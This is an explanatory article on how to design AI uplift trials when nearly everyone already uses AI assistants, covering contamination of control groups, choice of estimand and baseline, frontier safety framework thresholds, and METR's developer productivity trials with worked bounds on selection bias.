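# Finding untreated control groups once everyone already uses AI assistants

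## What a control group does, and how AI use has reached it

An uplift study measures how much access to an AI system changes people's performance on a task. It is usually a randomized trial, in which researchers randomly assign participants to work with or without the system and compare the results. The participants who work without it are the control group. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) list trials in software development, legal services, customer service, academic research and biological threats, and note that the results increasingly inform decisions about releasing and regulating AI models. In some of these trials, access to AI did not improve performance.

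AI research borrowed randomized trials from medicine, where patients in the control group usually can't get the experimental drug. But participants in an AI trial often already have an AI assistant on their phones and have probably used it for a year or two, which makes the control group less useful as a comparison.

### Two outcomes, one of them hidden

Suppose four people each write a short research memo, and graders mark each one out of 100. Each writer has two possible scores, one with an AI assistant and one without. Statisticians call these the writer's potential outcomes.

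| Writer | Score without AI | Score with AI | Effect of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 60 | 70 | +10 |
| Joel | 50 | 70 | +20 |
| Marta | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| Tom | 40 | 70 | +30 |
| Average | 57.5 | 72.5 | +15 |

No researcher sees this whole table, because Ines writes the memo only once, with the assistant or without it. If she uses the assistant, her counterfactual is the 60 she would have scored without it. In symbols, person *i* has outcomes Y*ᵢ*(1) with AI and Y*ᵢ*(0) without it. The effect on that person is Y*ᵢ*(1) − Y*ᵢ*(0), but researchers can observe only one of the two terms.

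The average effect is easier to estimate than any individual effect. If two of the four writers are chosen at random to use AI, subtracting the control pair's average score from the treated pair's gives an estimate of 0, 5, 10, 20, 25 or 30 points, depending on which of the six possible pairs is chosen. A single estimate can be far off, but all six are equally likely and their mean is 15, the true average effect. With several hundred participants instead of four, most random assignments would give an estimate close to the true average. Random assignment makes the control group's average an unbiased estimate of what the treated group would have scored without AI.

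Random assignment matters here because when people choose for themselves whether to use AI, their reasons may be related to how well they write. If the two weakest writers, Joel and Tom, use the assistant and the other two don't, both pairs average 70. The comparison then shows no effect, although AI has raised Joel's score by 20 points and Tom's by 30.

The arithmetic also assumes that one person's treatment does not affect another person's result, an assumption statisticians call non-interference. The table therefore gives Tom one score without AI, whatever happens to the other three writers. But suppose Tom is in the control group and sits next to Joel, who is using the assistant and passes on a good outline. Tom might score 55 instead of 40. He would no longer have a single score without AI, because his result would depend on who else had it. With two of the four writers treated, he could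 have as many as six potential outcomes instead of two.

### Three kinds of validity

Methodologists sort the ways a trial can mislead by the type of validity affected. Internal validity is the extent to which access to AI, rather than something else, caused the difference between the groups. External validity is the extent to which the result carries over to other people, tasks and times. Construct validity is the extent to which what the researchers set up matches the idea they meant to study.

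Definitions of construct validity vary in a way that matters for control groups. Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, explain it mostly through outcome measures, for example whether a test score captures coding competence or only some easily scored slice of it. Paskov and colleagues apply it to the control condition as well, so that a trial loses construct validity when its control group fails to represent the relevant counterfactual. The wider definition is the more useful one here. A trial can measure memo quality perfectly and still compare AI users with the wrong people. (Kelly and colleagues also keep a separate heading, statistical conclusion validity, for problems such as samples too small to detect an effect.)

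AI use among control participants can damage internal, construct or external validity. A participant who secretly consults a chatbot during the test weakens internal validity. Construct validity suffers when researchers take AI away from habitual users for an afternoon and call them "people without AI". A result from participants who were novice users in 2024 may have little external validity for today's practised users.

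### How a control participant may already be treated

The most obvious way AI reaches a control group is through use during the study, which is called contamination. A control participant might open a chatbot in another window, or use a permitted program that turns out to have a built-in assistant. If each control participant in the memo example had a 50% chance of doing this, and those who did got the full benefit, the control average would rise from 57.5 to 65 and the expected estimate would fall from 15 points to 7.5.

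Prior exposure works more slowly. Even a participant who obeys every rule on the day may arrive with skills, habits and expectations changed by months of AI use. There is some evidence of changed habits in Kemp's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026), where frequent users report spending less time searching and writing since they began using AI at work. Less practice might make them worse at these tasks, but they might also improve by learning from the assistant. Prior exposure also affects how well participants score when they use AI. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that a complete novice would probably show little uplift, but might succeed after six months of learning the tools.

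Control participants can also be exposed to AI indirectly. Someone who has never used a chatbot still reads web pages that other people wrote with one and asks advice from colleagues who use one. *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), from the programming question-and-answer site Stack Overflow, reports that 83% of respondents search online for answers and 70% ask an AI. Even those who search may get an AI's answer, since search engines now often show an AI-written overview where they once sent the reader to a human answer. When developers want something specific, 72% turn to the people they work with, many of whom will have asked an AI themselves.

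Random assignment balances whatever is settled by the time of the draw. That includes prior exposure, so heavy users and abstainers are spread evenly across the groups, apart from chance differences that shrink as the sample grows. Surroundings outside the study are balanced in much the same way, because both groups live with the same internet and the same sort of colleagues. Contamination, however, happens after the draw. It matters mostly in the control group, since the treated participants have AI anyway. Spillover from treated participants to control participants, like Joel's outline, also happens after the draw, so even careful randomization won't balance it.

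Balance makes two groups alike without making either of them untreated. Suppose a year of daily use has lowered all four writers' unaided scores by 10 points and left their scores with AI unchanged. The control group's expected average is now 47.5, and the trial finds an effect of 25 points. If they have instead learned from the assistant and gained 10 points unaided, the trial finds an effect of 5. In both cases the randomization has worked, the groups are comparable, and the trial correctly measures how much worse these particular people do today if they have to work without AI. Someone who wanted to know how they compare with writers who had never had AI would need the original 15, and couldn't tell from the trial's data that the number had changed.

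AI-shaped surroundings can have a similar effect even though both groups share them. Control participants have no assistant to ask, so they rely more on search results and colleagues and take in more AI output second-hand than treated participants do. If this raised each control writer's score by 5 points and left the treated writers' scores unchanged, the measured effect would shrink from the original 15 points to 10.

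### Who uses AI in 2026

How hard it is to find an untreated control group depends on the population. *New HEPI and Kortext Report* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026) found that 95% of 1,054 full-time British undergraduates used AI in some form, and 94% used it to support assessed work. The survey, for the Higher Education Policy Institute, a British think tank, took place in December 2025, according to Durham University's *HEPI survey says AI use is now “near universal” amongst students*. Researchers who recruit British undergraduates for a trial should therefore expect about one in twenty not to use AI.

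Software developers come close to that. JetBrains' *Which AI Coding Tools Do Developers Actually Use at Work?* (2026) reports that 90% of more than 10,000 professional developers worldwide regularly used at least one AI tool for their work in January. JetBrains, which makes programming tools, recruited mainly through Instagram advertisements that did not mention AI, to avoid attracting enthusiasts or sceptics. Fewer people use AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) reports that 59% of respondents used agents at work at any frequency, up from 31% in the company's 2025 survey. The 2026 respondents included students, executives and academic researchers as well as developers. Among developers, 40% used agents daily.

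Developers who use AI use it a lot. In Stack Overflow's larger annual survey, 73% of those with coding assistants or agents used them every day, and about a third of daily AI users spent four hours or more a day with AI. Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) reports that 80% of respondents use AI for at least an hour a day, but that figure closely matches the company's breakdown of hours among daily users, so it probably excludes non-users. The respondents are also self-selected, as Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) cautions, and the wording of the question about AI use changed this year, so the results are harder to compare with earlier years. Even so, the general picture is fairly clear, and it had a practical consequence for the evaluation organisation METR, which tried and failed to repeat an earlier trial with developers.

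Many US employees rarely or never use AI at work. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in August 2026, 53% used it at least a few times a year, 32% at least a few times a week, and 16% daily. Daily use was 44% in technology, 29% in finance, 24% in professional services, and between 8% and 17% in the other seven industries that Gallup tracks. These are probably the most reliable of the adoption figures, because Gallup recruits its panel by random sampling instead of relying on volunteers.

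A second national survey had similar results and also measured how much workers use AI. *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that 45.2% of employed adults used generative AI for their jobs in May, up from 40.7% the previous November, but that it accounted for only 6.3% of all working hours. If users and non-users work similar hours, users spend about 14% of their working time with it on average, so many of them still do most of their job without it.

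The general public falls somewhere between the students and the employees. Wham (2026), in *New CCIA Study Finds Three in Four Americans Have Used Generative AI*, reports that 75% of US adults have used generative AI, up from 45% two years earlier, and that 30% use it every day. CCIA is a trade association of technology companies, so it has reason to welcome a high number. The 75% covers anyone who has *ever* used AI, at home or elsewhere, which makes it the relevant figure for prior exposure. Many of the 47% of employees whom Gallup does not count as workplace users may well use a chatbot outside work.

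A rough calculation turns these shares into recruiting effort. A trial whose participants are all non-users at the start needs non-users in both groups, because chance has to divide a single pool. For a trial of 110 people, and supposing that every eligible person agrees to take part, the numbers to screen are these:

| Population | Who counts as a non-user | Share | People to screen |
|---|---|---|---|
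| UK undergraduates | does not use AI in any form | 5% | 2,200 |
| Professional developers | no regular use of AI tools at work | 10% | 1,100 |
| US adults | has never used generative AI | 25% | 440 |
| US employees | uses AI at work less than a few times a year, or never | 47% | about 234 |

### What people who run these trials report

The median sample size of 110 comes from 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with 16 practitioners in July and August 2025. Fifteen were randomized trials that compared access to a language model with a control condition. Sample sizes ranged from fewer than 20 participants to nearly 5,000. Six studies concerned biology or biological risk, and three were unlikely ever to be published, for security or commercial reasons, so the interviews include experience missing from the literature. They do not show how often control groups go wrong. Of the 53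 people approached, 37 did not take part. Nearly all of those who did worked in the United States, and only one worked at an AI company. The interviews also predate the adoption figures above.

The control conditions the practitioners described varied considerably. Some studies allowed the control group basic internet search or other tools without AI, while others gave it human experts or alternative software. An effect of "AI access" therefore means something different from one study to the next. One interviewee gave the example of Copilot, an AI assistant for programmers. Programmers already had autocomplete and other aids in their editors before Copilot arrived, so a trial of Copilot measures what it adds to those. The comparison is "always relative to something", the interviewee said, and a reader who doesn't know what the comparison was cannot interpret the result.

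Paskov and colleagues distinguish a control condition, which is the comparison group inside one study, from a baseline, which is the reference point people use to compare results across studies or over time. The baseline moves as people and their tools change. One practitioner remarked that if researchers repeated a study with the same people six months later, those people would be more familiar with language models and would perform differently. The same practitioner described a "boiling frog" problem. If each new study compares the latest model with whatever people ordinarily use by then, each step may look small even though the total change since the first study is large. A fixed baseline avoids this problem, but it compares new results with working conditions that no longer exist.

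The practitioners grouped spillover and contamination together as interference. They thought spillover was most likely in classrooms, laboratories, workplaces and training programmes, where participants naturally swap strategies. One expected cheating, a form of contamination, to be "much more salient" than in a drug trial, especially if the control group has internet access, because patients who don't receive the drug probably can't get it elsewhere. Paskov and colleagues judge the standard remedies from other fields inadequate for interference and for the choice of control condition, but think existing methods remain largely adequate for shifting baselines. They also describe a trade-off that the practitioners repeatedly faced. Trials that run for weeks in real workplaces give participants more time and more reason to use AI or to pick up its output from others. Short, closely supervised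 tasks limit both kinds of interference, but may reflect little of how people actually work with AI.

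## Deciding which "without AI" the study should measure

"The effect of AI" on a task can mean several quantities, and a study designer has to choose one before recruiting anyone. Statisticians call the chosen quantity the estimand, and defining it means specifying the people, the treatment, and what the treatment is compared with. The comparison is the hard part here because "people without AI" could mean people who have never used it or daily users who have to manage without it for an afternoon, and these groups may perform quite differently.

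### One set of scores, four comparisons

In the earlier example of a research memo graded out of 100, suppose every writer has a search engine and a textbook. Someone who has never used AI scores 60. A regular user scores 52 when she has to work without AI, 70 with last year's assistant, and 75 with the new one. The two writers differ only in their history with AI, so the regular user would also score 60 today if she had never started using it.

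| New assistant compared with | Calculation | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Someone who never had AI | 75 − 60 | 15 |
| A regular user who has to work without AI today | 75 − 52 | 23 |
| The assistant people already have | 75 − 70 | 5 |
| A fixed set of older tools | 75 − 60 or 75 − 52 | 15 or 23, depending on who uses the tools |

The 8-point gap between 60 and 52 is the lasting effect of exposure, which is what regular use has done to the writer's unaided work. It accounts for the difference between the two larger figures:

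75 − 60 = (75 − 52) + (52 − 60) = 23 − 8 = 15

If the regular user lost the assistant today, she would lose 23 points. But 8 of those points only make up for unaided skill she lost by using AI, so she is 15 points better off than if she had never started. If using the assistant had instead improved her unaided work, losing it today would take away fewer points than she had gained overall by using AI.

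A trial can measure the 23 directly by randomly assigning regular users to work with or without the assistant. The 15 is harder to measure because people who have never used AI lack practice with it. If a trial recruits such people and gives half of them the new assistant, and that half averages 68 on the first day, the trial measures an uplift of 8. The other 7 points come only with experience. One researcher complained to Paskov and colleagues that people often confuse how well people use AI for a task now with how well they would do after a few more years of getting better at it. A study usually measures the first, while those who worry about safety want to know the second.

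Giving control groups the same tools every year makes results from different years easier to compare, because each new assistant is tested against the same search engine and textbook. But it doesn't hold the participants' experience constant. Even if a 2026 study gives its control group the software of 2021, most of the participants will already have used AI for a year or two.

### Which decision needs which comparison

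A company whose staff already use last year's assistant needs the 5, which compares the new assistant with last year's, to decide whether to pay for the upgrade. Medical researchers would call last year's assistant an active comparator, meaning that the control group receives an existing treatment instead of none. If the company relied on a trial that took AI away from regular users, it would estimate the benefit of upgrading at more than four times its actual size. The 23 is relevant when the same company wants to know how much a day-long outage would disrupt its work, or what would happen in the first weeks after it cancelled its licences. A company whose staff have never used AI should expect something like the newcomers' 8 at first and 15 later.

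Schools often care most about what pupils can do by themselves. For them, the main result is the 8-point gap between two scores without AI, the regular user's 52 and the never-user's 60. If a school banned AI for pupils who already used the new assistant, their coursework marks would drop by 23 points at first. The drop would shrink to 15 points if their unaided skills recovered completely, an assumption the school would need to check. A trial that lasts one afternoon can measure only the 23-point drop, but a school policy usually lasts for years.

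Someone judging AI's impact on society as a whole needs a comparison with a world in which AI assistants had never arrived. The 15-point difference comes closer to this than the 23-point difference, which includes the repair of lost skills as a benefit. But if AI-shaped web pages and colleagues have raised the never-user's score from 57 to 60, the full effect on the regular user is 18 points. A trial that randomizes individuals can't detect the extra 3 points, because both groups are exposed to these influences.

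A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know what the release would change. If last year's assistant stays on the market, the new one adds 5 points for a regular user. That figure may be all the developer needs for an ordinary product, but it is much less clearly the right one when the task is making a weapon.

### The baselines in OpenAI's safety frameworks

Some developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) have promised to add safeguards once a model's abilities pass a stated threshold. Paskov and colleagues cite the frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. A threshold for how much a model helps people needs a baseline.

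OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets an explicit baseline for biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches the "High" level if it gives novices (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats, "relative to unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021". ChatGPT did not appear until late 2022, so for most people this baseline means having no AI assistant. OpenAI promises not to release a High model until it has strong safeguards against misuse in place.

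This wording specifies which tools the comparison allows but not who uses them. OpenAI doesn't give a number for "meaningful", but suppose it had set the threshold at 20 points in the memo example. The new assistant would meet the threshold in a trial with regular AI users, who score 52 with the old tools, but not in a trial with people who had never used AI. This ambiguity hardly mattered in 2021 because there were few regular users to recruit, but now it could decide the result.

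OpenAI uses other reference points elsewhere in the same framework. For AI that speeds up AI research, the High threshold is an impact equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, relative to those researchers' "2024 baseline". That baseline is also fixed, but it includes AI, because OpenAI's researchers already had ChatGPT in 2024. For cyberattacks, the High threshold is that a model removes "existing bottlenecks", with no year given, so the baseline presumably changes as attackers' tools improve. OpenAI also tracks a risk only if it is "net new", meaning that nobody could cause the same harm with existing tools and no frontier AI. The framework gives 2021 only as an example of the date those tools might come from.

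Some thresholds can be tested without a control group. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concludes that the Astra model reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks, the one above High. A model can reach that level by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human intervention. OpenAI tested this on a hardened browser and operating system, where the model built working attacks. The test did not involve a comparison with what a person could have done without the model.

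The 2021 baseline appears in at least one later document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets legal requirements in California and the European Union. It repeats the 2021 wording in the second of its three risk tiers for biological and chemical weapons. The lowest tier covers models with a minimal advantage over "publicly available information or search engines", with no date given for that comparison. Because search results now include AI-written answers, an unchanged model could look less helpful by this comparison each year. When it published this document in May, OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach.

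On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because the framework no longer fitted the systems the company was building (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). Two weeks later, OpenAI judged Astra by the cyber threshold of April 2025, so the 2021 baseline for weapons was probably still in force then as well. A designer who wants a study to inform OpenAI's decisions should check the framework's wording again before choosing the control condition.

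OpenAI doesn't always wait for proof of uplift before it acts. It treated ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a web browser, as High for biological and chemical risks at launch, while acknowledging that it had no definitive evidence of uplift in those areas. The Frontier Governance Framework describes this as a general practice when the company cannot rule out that a model has crossed a threshold. An uplift study may therefore be most useful to OpenAI when it can rule out a large effect, which requires the right comparison. An uplift of 5 points over last year's assistant doesn't rule out a large effect, because it is compatible with an uplift of 15 or 23 points over the tools of 2021.

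### Should misuse studies count the models already available?

Someone planning an attack will use whatever help is available. If anyone can download a model that brings an attacker to 70 points, withholding one that would bring the same attacker to 75 prevents only a 5-point gain, and it also keeps the better model from legitimate users. This is the main argument for comparing new models with existing ones. Paskov and colleagues cite improvements in openly available models as one reason baselines go out of date.

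A fixed baseline also becomes less informative once models have passed it. Suppose a developer starts to worry at 10 points above the never-user's 60. Last year's assistant, at 70, has already reached that level, and the new one and every better model after it will too. Each time, the developer learns that safeguards are necessary but not whether that release increases the risk.

On the other side is the "boiling frog" problem of small steps that add up. Suppose each year's assistant adds 5 points for a regular user:

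| Year | Score with that year's assistant | Gain over the previous year's | Gain over a never-user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | – | 10 |
| 2 | 75 | 5 | 15 |
| 3 | 80 | 5 | 20 |
| 4 | 85 | 5 | 25 |
| 5 | 90 | 5 | 30 |

A developer that has decided to stop at an uplift of 20 points would stop in the third year under the fixed baseline, but never under the moving one. With a moving baseline, each model the developer releases also reduces the uplift measured for its later models, because it becomes part of what attackers "already have". Competitors' releases can have the same effect.

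The choice of baseline depends largely on whether the existing model will stay available. Nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it, so a study can reasonably treat its help as permanently available to attackers. But if a model runs only on the developer's own computers, the developer can tighten its safeguards after release. Comparing a new model with one of these assumes that the earlier release will stay as it is, which may be what the developer should reconsider.

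OpenAI uses both kinds of baseline, at different stages. It compares a model with the tools of 2021 to decide whether the model counts as High for biological and chemical weapons. When it then decides whether its safeguards are sufficient, it also considers the risk that other companies' models already pose. If another developer releases an equally capable model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements, provided that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, OpenAI announces it publicly, and its safeguards remain more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported that the policy changes in this version of the framework split AI safety and security experts.

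The conditions make a race to the bottom less likely, but risk could still build up gradually. Each adjustment is judged on whether it "meaningfully" increases the overall risk, and a series of small steps could pass that test every time. It seems better to keep the two measurements separate, using the fixed baseline to judge how dangerous a capability has become and existing models to judge what one more release adds. Readers who mistake one figure for the other will be misled, so a study should report both if it has the resources.

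### What a no-AI group costs, and what it provides

METR published an account of a large misuse trial, written by one of the researchers who ran it with the research group Active Site. In the summer of 2025, they randomly assigned 153 people without laboratory experience to work with AI models or with the internet only. Over eight weeks, the participants attempted basic laboratory tasks of the kind involved in reconstructing a virus from its genetic sequence. AI seemed to help with individual steps, but it had no significant effect on whether participants completed all three core tasks. This surprised most of the biologists and forecasters who had made predictions.

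Four new frontier models appeared while the trial was running, so a control group defined as using "the best assistant already available" would have had an outdated definition before the participants finished. The internet-only condition did not depend on which model was newest. The researcher also values it because experts had disagreed about how much novices could do unaided, and a later trial that finds an uplift of, say, 15 percentage points will be easier to interpret. However, this baseline is for novices with the internet of 2025, while OpenAI's framework specifies the tools of 2021.

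The effect measured in the trial may also differ from the effect on more practised users. About 40% of the participants never uploaded an image to the AI models, although a photograph of a failed experiment might have helped a model find the fault. The researcher isn't sure whether this made a difference. If it did, more experienced users could gain more from the same models, and a developer planning for the next few years would need to allow for that.

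The trial cost $1.9 million. Most of that was fixed, and the researcher considers it straightforward to add another AI model once participants have been recruited. A trial with three groups could therefore compare a new model with both the internet alone and an existing model. But dividing 153 people among three groups instead of two leaves 51 in each instead of about 76, which makes the margin of error on any comparison between two groups about 22% wider. This matters most when comparing the two models, because the difference between them is usually the smallest.

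### What a protocol should state

One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that the reports developers publish with their models often omit whether participants had a day or a week, and whether they took a multiple-choice exam or planned something in detail. Several interviewees wanted researchers to describe the technology or way of working that AI replaces, and to agree on standard control conditions for common settings such as academic research. Until such standards exist, each study's protocol has to describe its own control condition in full.

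The protocol should begin with the decision the study is meant to inform and any threshold the result will be compared against. It should then describe the participants' history with AI in terms specific enough to check, such as "uses an assistant at least weekly" rather than "familiar with AI". For the control group, it should list the permitted tools with their versions or dates, and say whether search results may include AI-written answers and whether built-in writing or coding aids are allowed. It should describe the treatment group's model and settings in the same detail, and set the same time limit for both groups. It should also say whether the researchers want to measure the effect on people as they use AI today or after more practice, and which reference point they will use to compare the result with earlier studies.

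For the memo trial, the estimand might be the difference in average score between analysts who work with the new assistant and analysts who work with a standard textbook and a search engine whose AI answers are switched off. Both groups would consist of analysts who have used an AI assistant at least weekly for the past six months, and the scores would come from one three-hour session in March 2027. This difference corresponds to the 23 and includes the effect of any unaided skill the analysts have lost. A company deciding whether to upgrade would need a different study.

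## Recruiting people who can go without AI

The analysts in the memo trial all use an AI assistant at least weekly, and half of them would have to write for three hours without one. Some will refuse to take part, and there is little reason to expect them to resemble those who agree. Recruiting people who hardly use AI avoids this problem, but these people may differ from regular users in ability, work and attitude, and they need time to learn the tool.

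### METR's trials with software developers

METR has twice asked experienced open-source developers to give up AI for part of their work. The first trial ran from February to June 2025, with 16 developers and 246 tasks on projects they were already working on. METR randomized tasks instead of people. Developers described each task in advance, and a random draw then decided whether they could use AI for it. Fortune reported that most developers chose tools such as the code editor Cursor Pro when they could use AI. Each developer worked under both conditions, which keeps differences in skill between developers out of the comparison.

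Developers took 19% longer to complete tasks with AI. Yet they believed AI had sped them up, overestimating its effect on their time by an average of 40 percentage points, according to a later report on a survey of technical workers (METR, 2026).

In August 2025 METR began a larger trial to find out whether newer tools had changed the result of its first one. The new trial had 57 developers, with a median of ten years' experience, and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial. METR cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) concluded in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that the new data gave an unreliable signal of AI's current effect.

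| Trial | Developers | Hourly pay | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | $150 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, returning developers | 10 | $50 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, new developers | 47 | $50 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

By these estimates, a task that takes ten hours by hand took the first group 11.9 hours with AI in early 2025 and the returning developers 8.2 hours later that year. But both later intervals include zero, and the tools, the pay and most of the participants changed between the trials. METR still thinks AI probably speeds developers up more than it did in early 2025, based mainly on conversations with participants. METR (2026) calls the trial data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase.

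When METR tried to repeat its study, 57 developers took part, but some people and tasks were missing. A growing share of developers said they would not want to do half their work without AI. Among those METR surveyed, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them by hand. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it. The Next Web's *Developers won’t work without AI anymore* (2026) overstated the refusals when it reported that METR could not repeat its study because developers refused to participate.

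Some developers were also less likely to finish a task when it was randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of his AI-free tasks. Others could not say how long a task had taken because they worked on something else while an AI agent was running. METR considered these two problems less serious than the missing people and tasks.

### What missing tasks do to the estimate

Suppose a developer has 100 tasks that would each take the same time by hand. AI would save 10% of the time on 60 of them and 50% on the other 40, so the average saving is 26%:

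(60 × 10% + 40 × 50%) ÷ 100 = 26%

If she withholds some of the 40 tasks on which AI helps most, the estimate falls.

| Tasks withheld | Tasks in the study | Estimated saving |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 26% |
| Half of the 40 | 80 | 20% |
| All of the 40 | 60 | 10% |

Randomization can't correct this, because she withholds the tasks before they can be randomized. The comparison is still fair for the 80 tasks she submits, and 20% is the correct answer for them, but it doesn't apply to all her work. A larger trial would only estimate the same 20% more precisely. The same arithmetic applies to people if 40 out of 100 developers stand to gain a lot from AI and half of those 40 decline to take part.

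METR concludes that its estimates are probably a lower bound on how much AI speeds these developers up. This holds only if AI saves more time on the tasks that developers withhold. Developers choose those tasks based on how much they expect AI to help, and the first trial showed that such expectations can be badly wrong on average. They may still be able to tell which tasks AI helps with most, in which case the estimates are biased downward, as METR describes. But if their forecasts are close to guesswork, they withhold something like a random selection of tasks, which biases the estimates little. A trial can partly check this by collecting a forecast for each task before random assignment and testing whether AI saves more time on the tasks with higher forecasts.

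Unfinished tasks bias the estimate in a different way, because developers abandon them after random assignment and mostly in one condition. Suppose each condition receives a second set of 100 tasks, of which 60 take 2 hours by hand or 1.8 with AI, and 40 take 10 hours by hand or 5 with AI. Developers who finish everything average 5.2 hours per task by hand and 3.08 with AI, a saving of 41%. If they abandon half of the long tasks when working by hand, the by-hand average for finished tasks drops to 4 hours and the saving appears to be 23%. If they abandon all the long tasks when working by hand, that average drops to 2 hours, and AI appears to make the work take 54% longer.

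Adjusting for how long developers expected each task to take by hand would remove part of this error, because it compares tasks of similar expected length. In the worst case, it would recover the 10% saving on short tasks but could not estimate the saving on long ones, because nobody finished any long tasks by hand.

### Putting bounds on what is missing

If researchers know how much is missing, they can work out how far it could have moved the result. The economist Charles Manski proposed filling the gaps with the most extreme values they could take. In the first example, the developer withholds 20 of her 100 tasks and the other 80 show an average saving of 20%. AI can't save more than 100% of the time on a task. There is no natural limit to how much it might slow one down, so the researchers have to assume one, for instance that it never more than doubles the time (a saving of −100%). The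 average over all 100 tasks then lies between these two values:

- lowest: 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × (−100%) = −4%
- highest: 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 100% = 36%

This range contains the true 26%, but it is too wide to show that AI helps at all. It narrows to 16% to 36% if we assume AI never slows down a withheld task, and to 20% to 36% if we assume AI saves at least as much on the withheld tasks as on the submitted ones. METR's lower-bound interpretation depends on that last assumption, and a reader who distrusts developers' forecasts can use a wider range. None of these ranges includes sampling error.

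METR's published figures are not enough for this calculation. The 30% to 50% figure is the share of developers who withheld at least some tasks, and the share of tasks they withheld could be much smaller. METR estimates only that selection affects a minority of developers and a minority of tasks. Future trials could fill this gap with little effort by asking participants to log and give a forecast for every task they start during the study, including those they don't submit. Researchers should also record how many people they invited and how many declined because of the AI-free condition.

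Manski's bounds are most useful when little data is missing. About 2% of the people METR emailed for its survey responded, so the bounds for everyone invited would cover nearly the whole range of possible answers.

Another economist, David Lee, developed bounds for trials in which one group loses more of its results than the other. In the second example, developers finish all 100 tasks with AI but only 80 by hand. Lee's method removes the surplus of 20 from the AI condition, first by dropping the slowest 20 tasks and then, starting again from all 100, by dropping the quickest 20.

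| AI tasks removed | Average with AI | Average by hand | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.08 hours | 4 hours | 23% |
| Slowest 20 | 2.6 hours | 4 hours | 35% |
| Quickest 20 | 3.4 hours | 4 hours | 15% |

The saving on tasks that developers would finish in either condition therefore lies between 15% and 35%, and in this example it is 35%. The 41% saving on the full set falls outside the range because the full set includes long tasks that nobody would finish by hand. The method also assumes that taking AI away never makes people finish a task they would otherwise have dropped. It can't correct for withheld tasks, which are removed before the draw and so are missing from both conditions.

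### Would METR's remedies work?

METR has proposed several changes to its design, the most direct of which is higher pay, because it addresses developers' reason for withholding tasks. Suppose a developer has a task that takes 10 hours by hand and 5 with AI, and she would use AI for it outside the study. She values an hour of her time at $200, including the tedium of working by hand. If she submits the task, she has an even chance of being allowed to use AI. At $50 an hour, she earns $250 if AI is allowed, for hours she would have worked anyway. If it isn't, she earns $500 but works five extra hours, which she values at $1,000. She loses $125 on average, so she withholds the task. At $150 an hour, she gains $625 on average and submits it.

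If *w* is the hourly pay and *v* is what an hour is worth to her, she withholds any task on which AI would save more than this share of the time:

2*w* ÷ (*v* + *w*)

The threshold is 40% at $50 an hour and 86% at $150. From her original 100 tasks, the study would find a saving of 10% at the lower rate and the true 26% at the higher one. This suggests that METR's pay cut could have contributed substantially to the selection, although METR attributes it mainly to developers' rising expectations of AI. The two causes also reinforce each other, because as AI saves more time, more tasks pass the threshold and researchers have to pay more to keep them in. A task on which AI saves 90% would require about $164 an hour. METR likewise expects that randomized trials may become more expensive as the extra effort of working without AI grows.

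The same survey gives a rough idea of what longer abstinence might cost. The median participant said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month, or $2,900 for someone paid $10,000 a month. An offer at the median would attract only about half of such people, the half who value AI less. METR considers these answers weak evidence, partly because an AI model estimated the salaries and partly because the answers varied widely, with some people offering more than their entire estimated wage. Deactivation experiments, which randomly assign people to stop using AI for a set time, have to recruit from the same pool.

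Short, intensive studies are less demanding for participants. Someone who won't do half of a month's work without AI may agree to a single well-paid day without it, and researchers can more easily make sure that people follow the rules for a day. But a task that takes 20 hours without AI doesn't fit into a day. Developers in METR's trial were already avoiding tasks like that, so a short study may exclude the same tasks that participants would have avoided in a longer one.

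When researchers choose the tasks, participants can't withhold any, but the result depends on which tasks the researchers choose. *Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) distinguishes the time AI saves on old tasks, which people would choose without it, from the time it saves on new tasks, which they choose once they have it. The gain in the value of a person's work lies between the two. METR gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard for her data. Building it by hand would have taken far longer, but it matters little to her project, and she would probably never have built it without AI. A trial that set the dashboard as its task would find a very large time saving and exaggerate what AI is worth to her. A trial made up only of tasks from before she had AI would miss any useful new work that AI makes possible.

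METR also suggests randomizing people instead of tasks, so that each participant uses AI for everything or for nothing. A developer then has less reason to hold back particular tasks. She does, however, face an even chance of doing all her study work by hand, which will put off more people than the certainty of doing half of it that way. METR acknowledges this, as well as the loss of precision. To see how large that loss could be, suppose that lasting differences between developers account for 30% of the variation in task times and that AI helps everyone equally. METR's developers contributed about 14 tasks each, so randomizing developers would multiply the variance of the estimate by

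(1 + 13 × 0.3) ÷ (1 − 0.3) = 7

and make its confidence interval about 2.6 times as wide. The interval for the new developers would grow from 24 percentage points to more than 60. Adjusting for each person's speed before the study would recover some of that precision, but randomizing people still looks like the weakest of the four remedies for a trial of this size.

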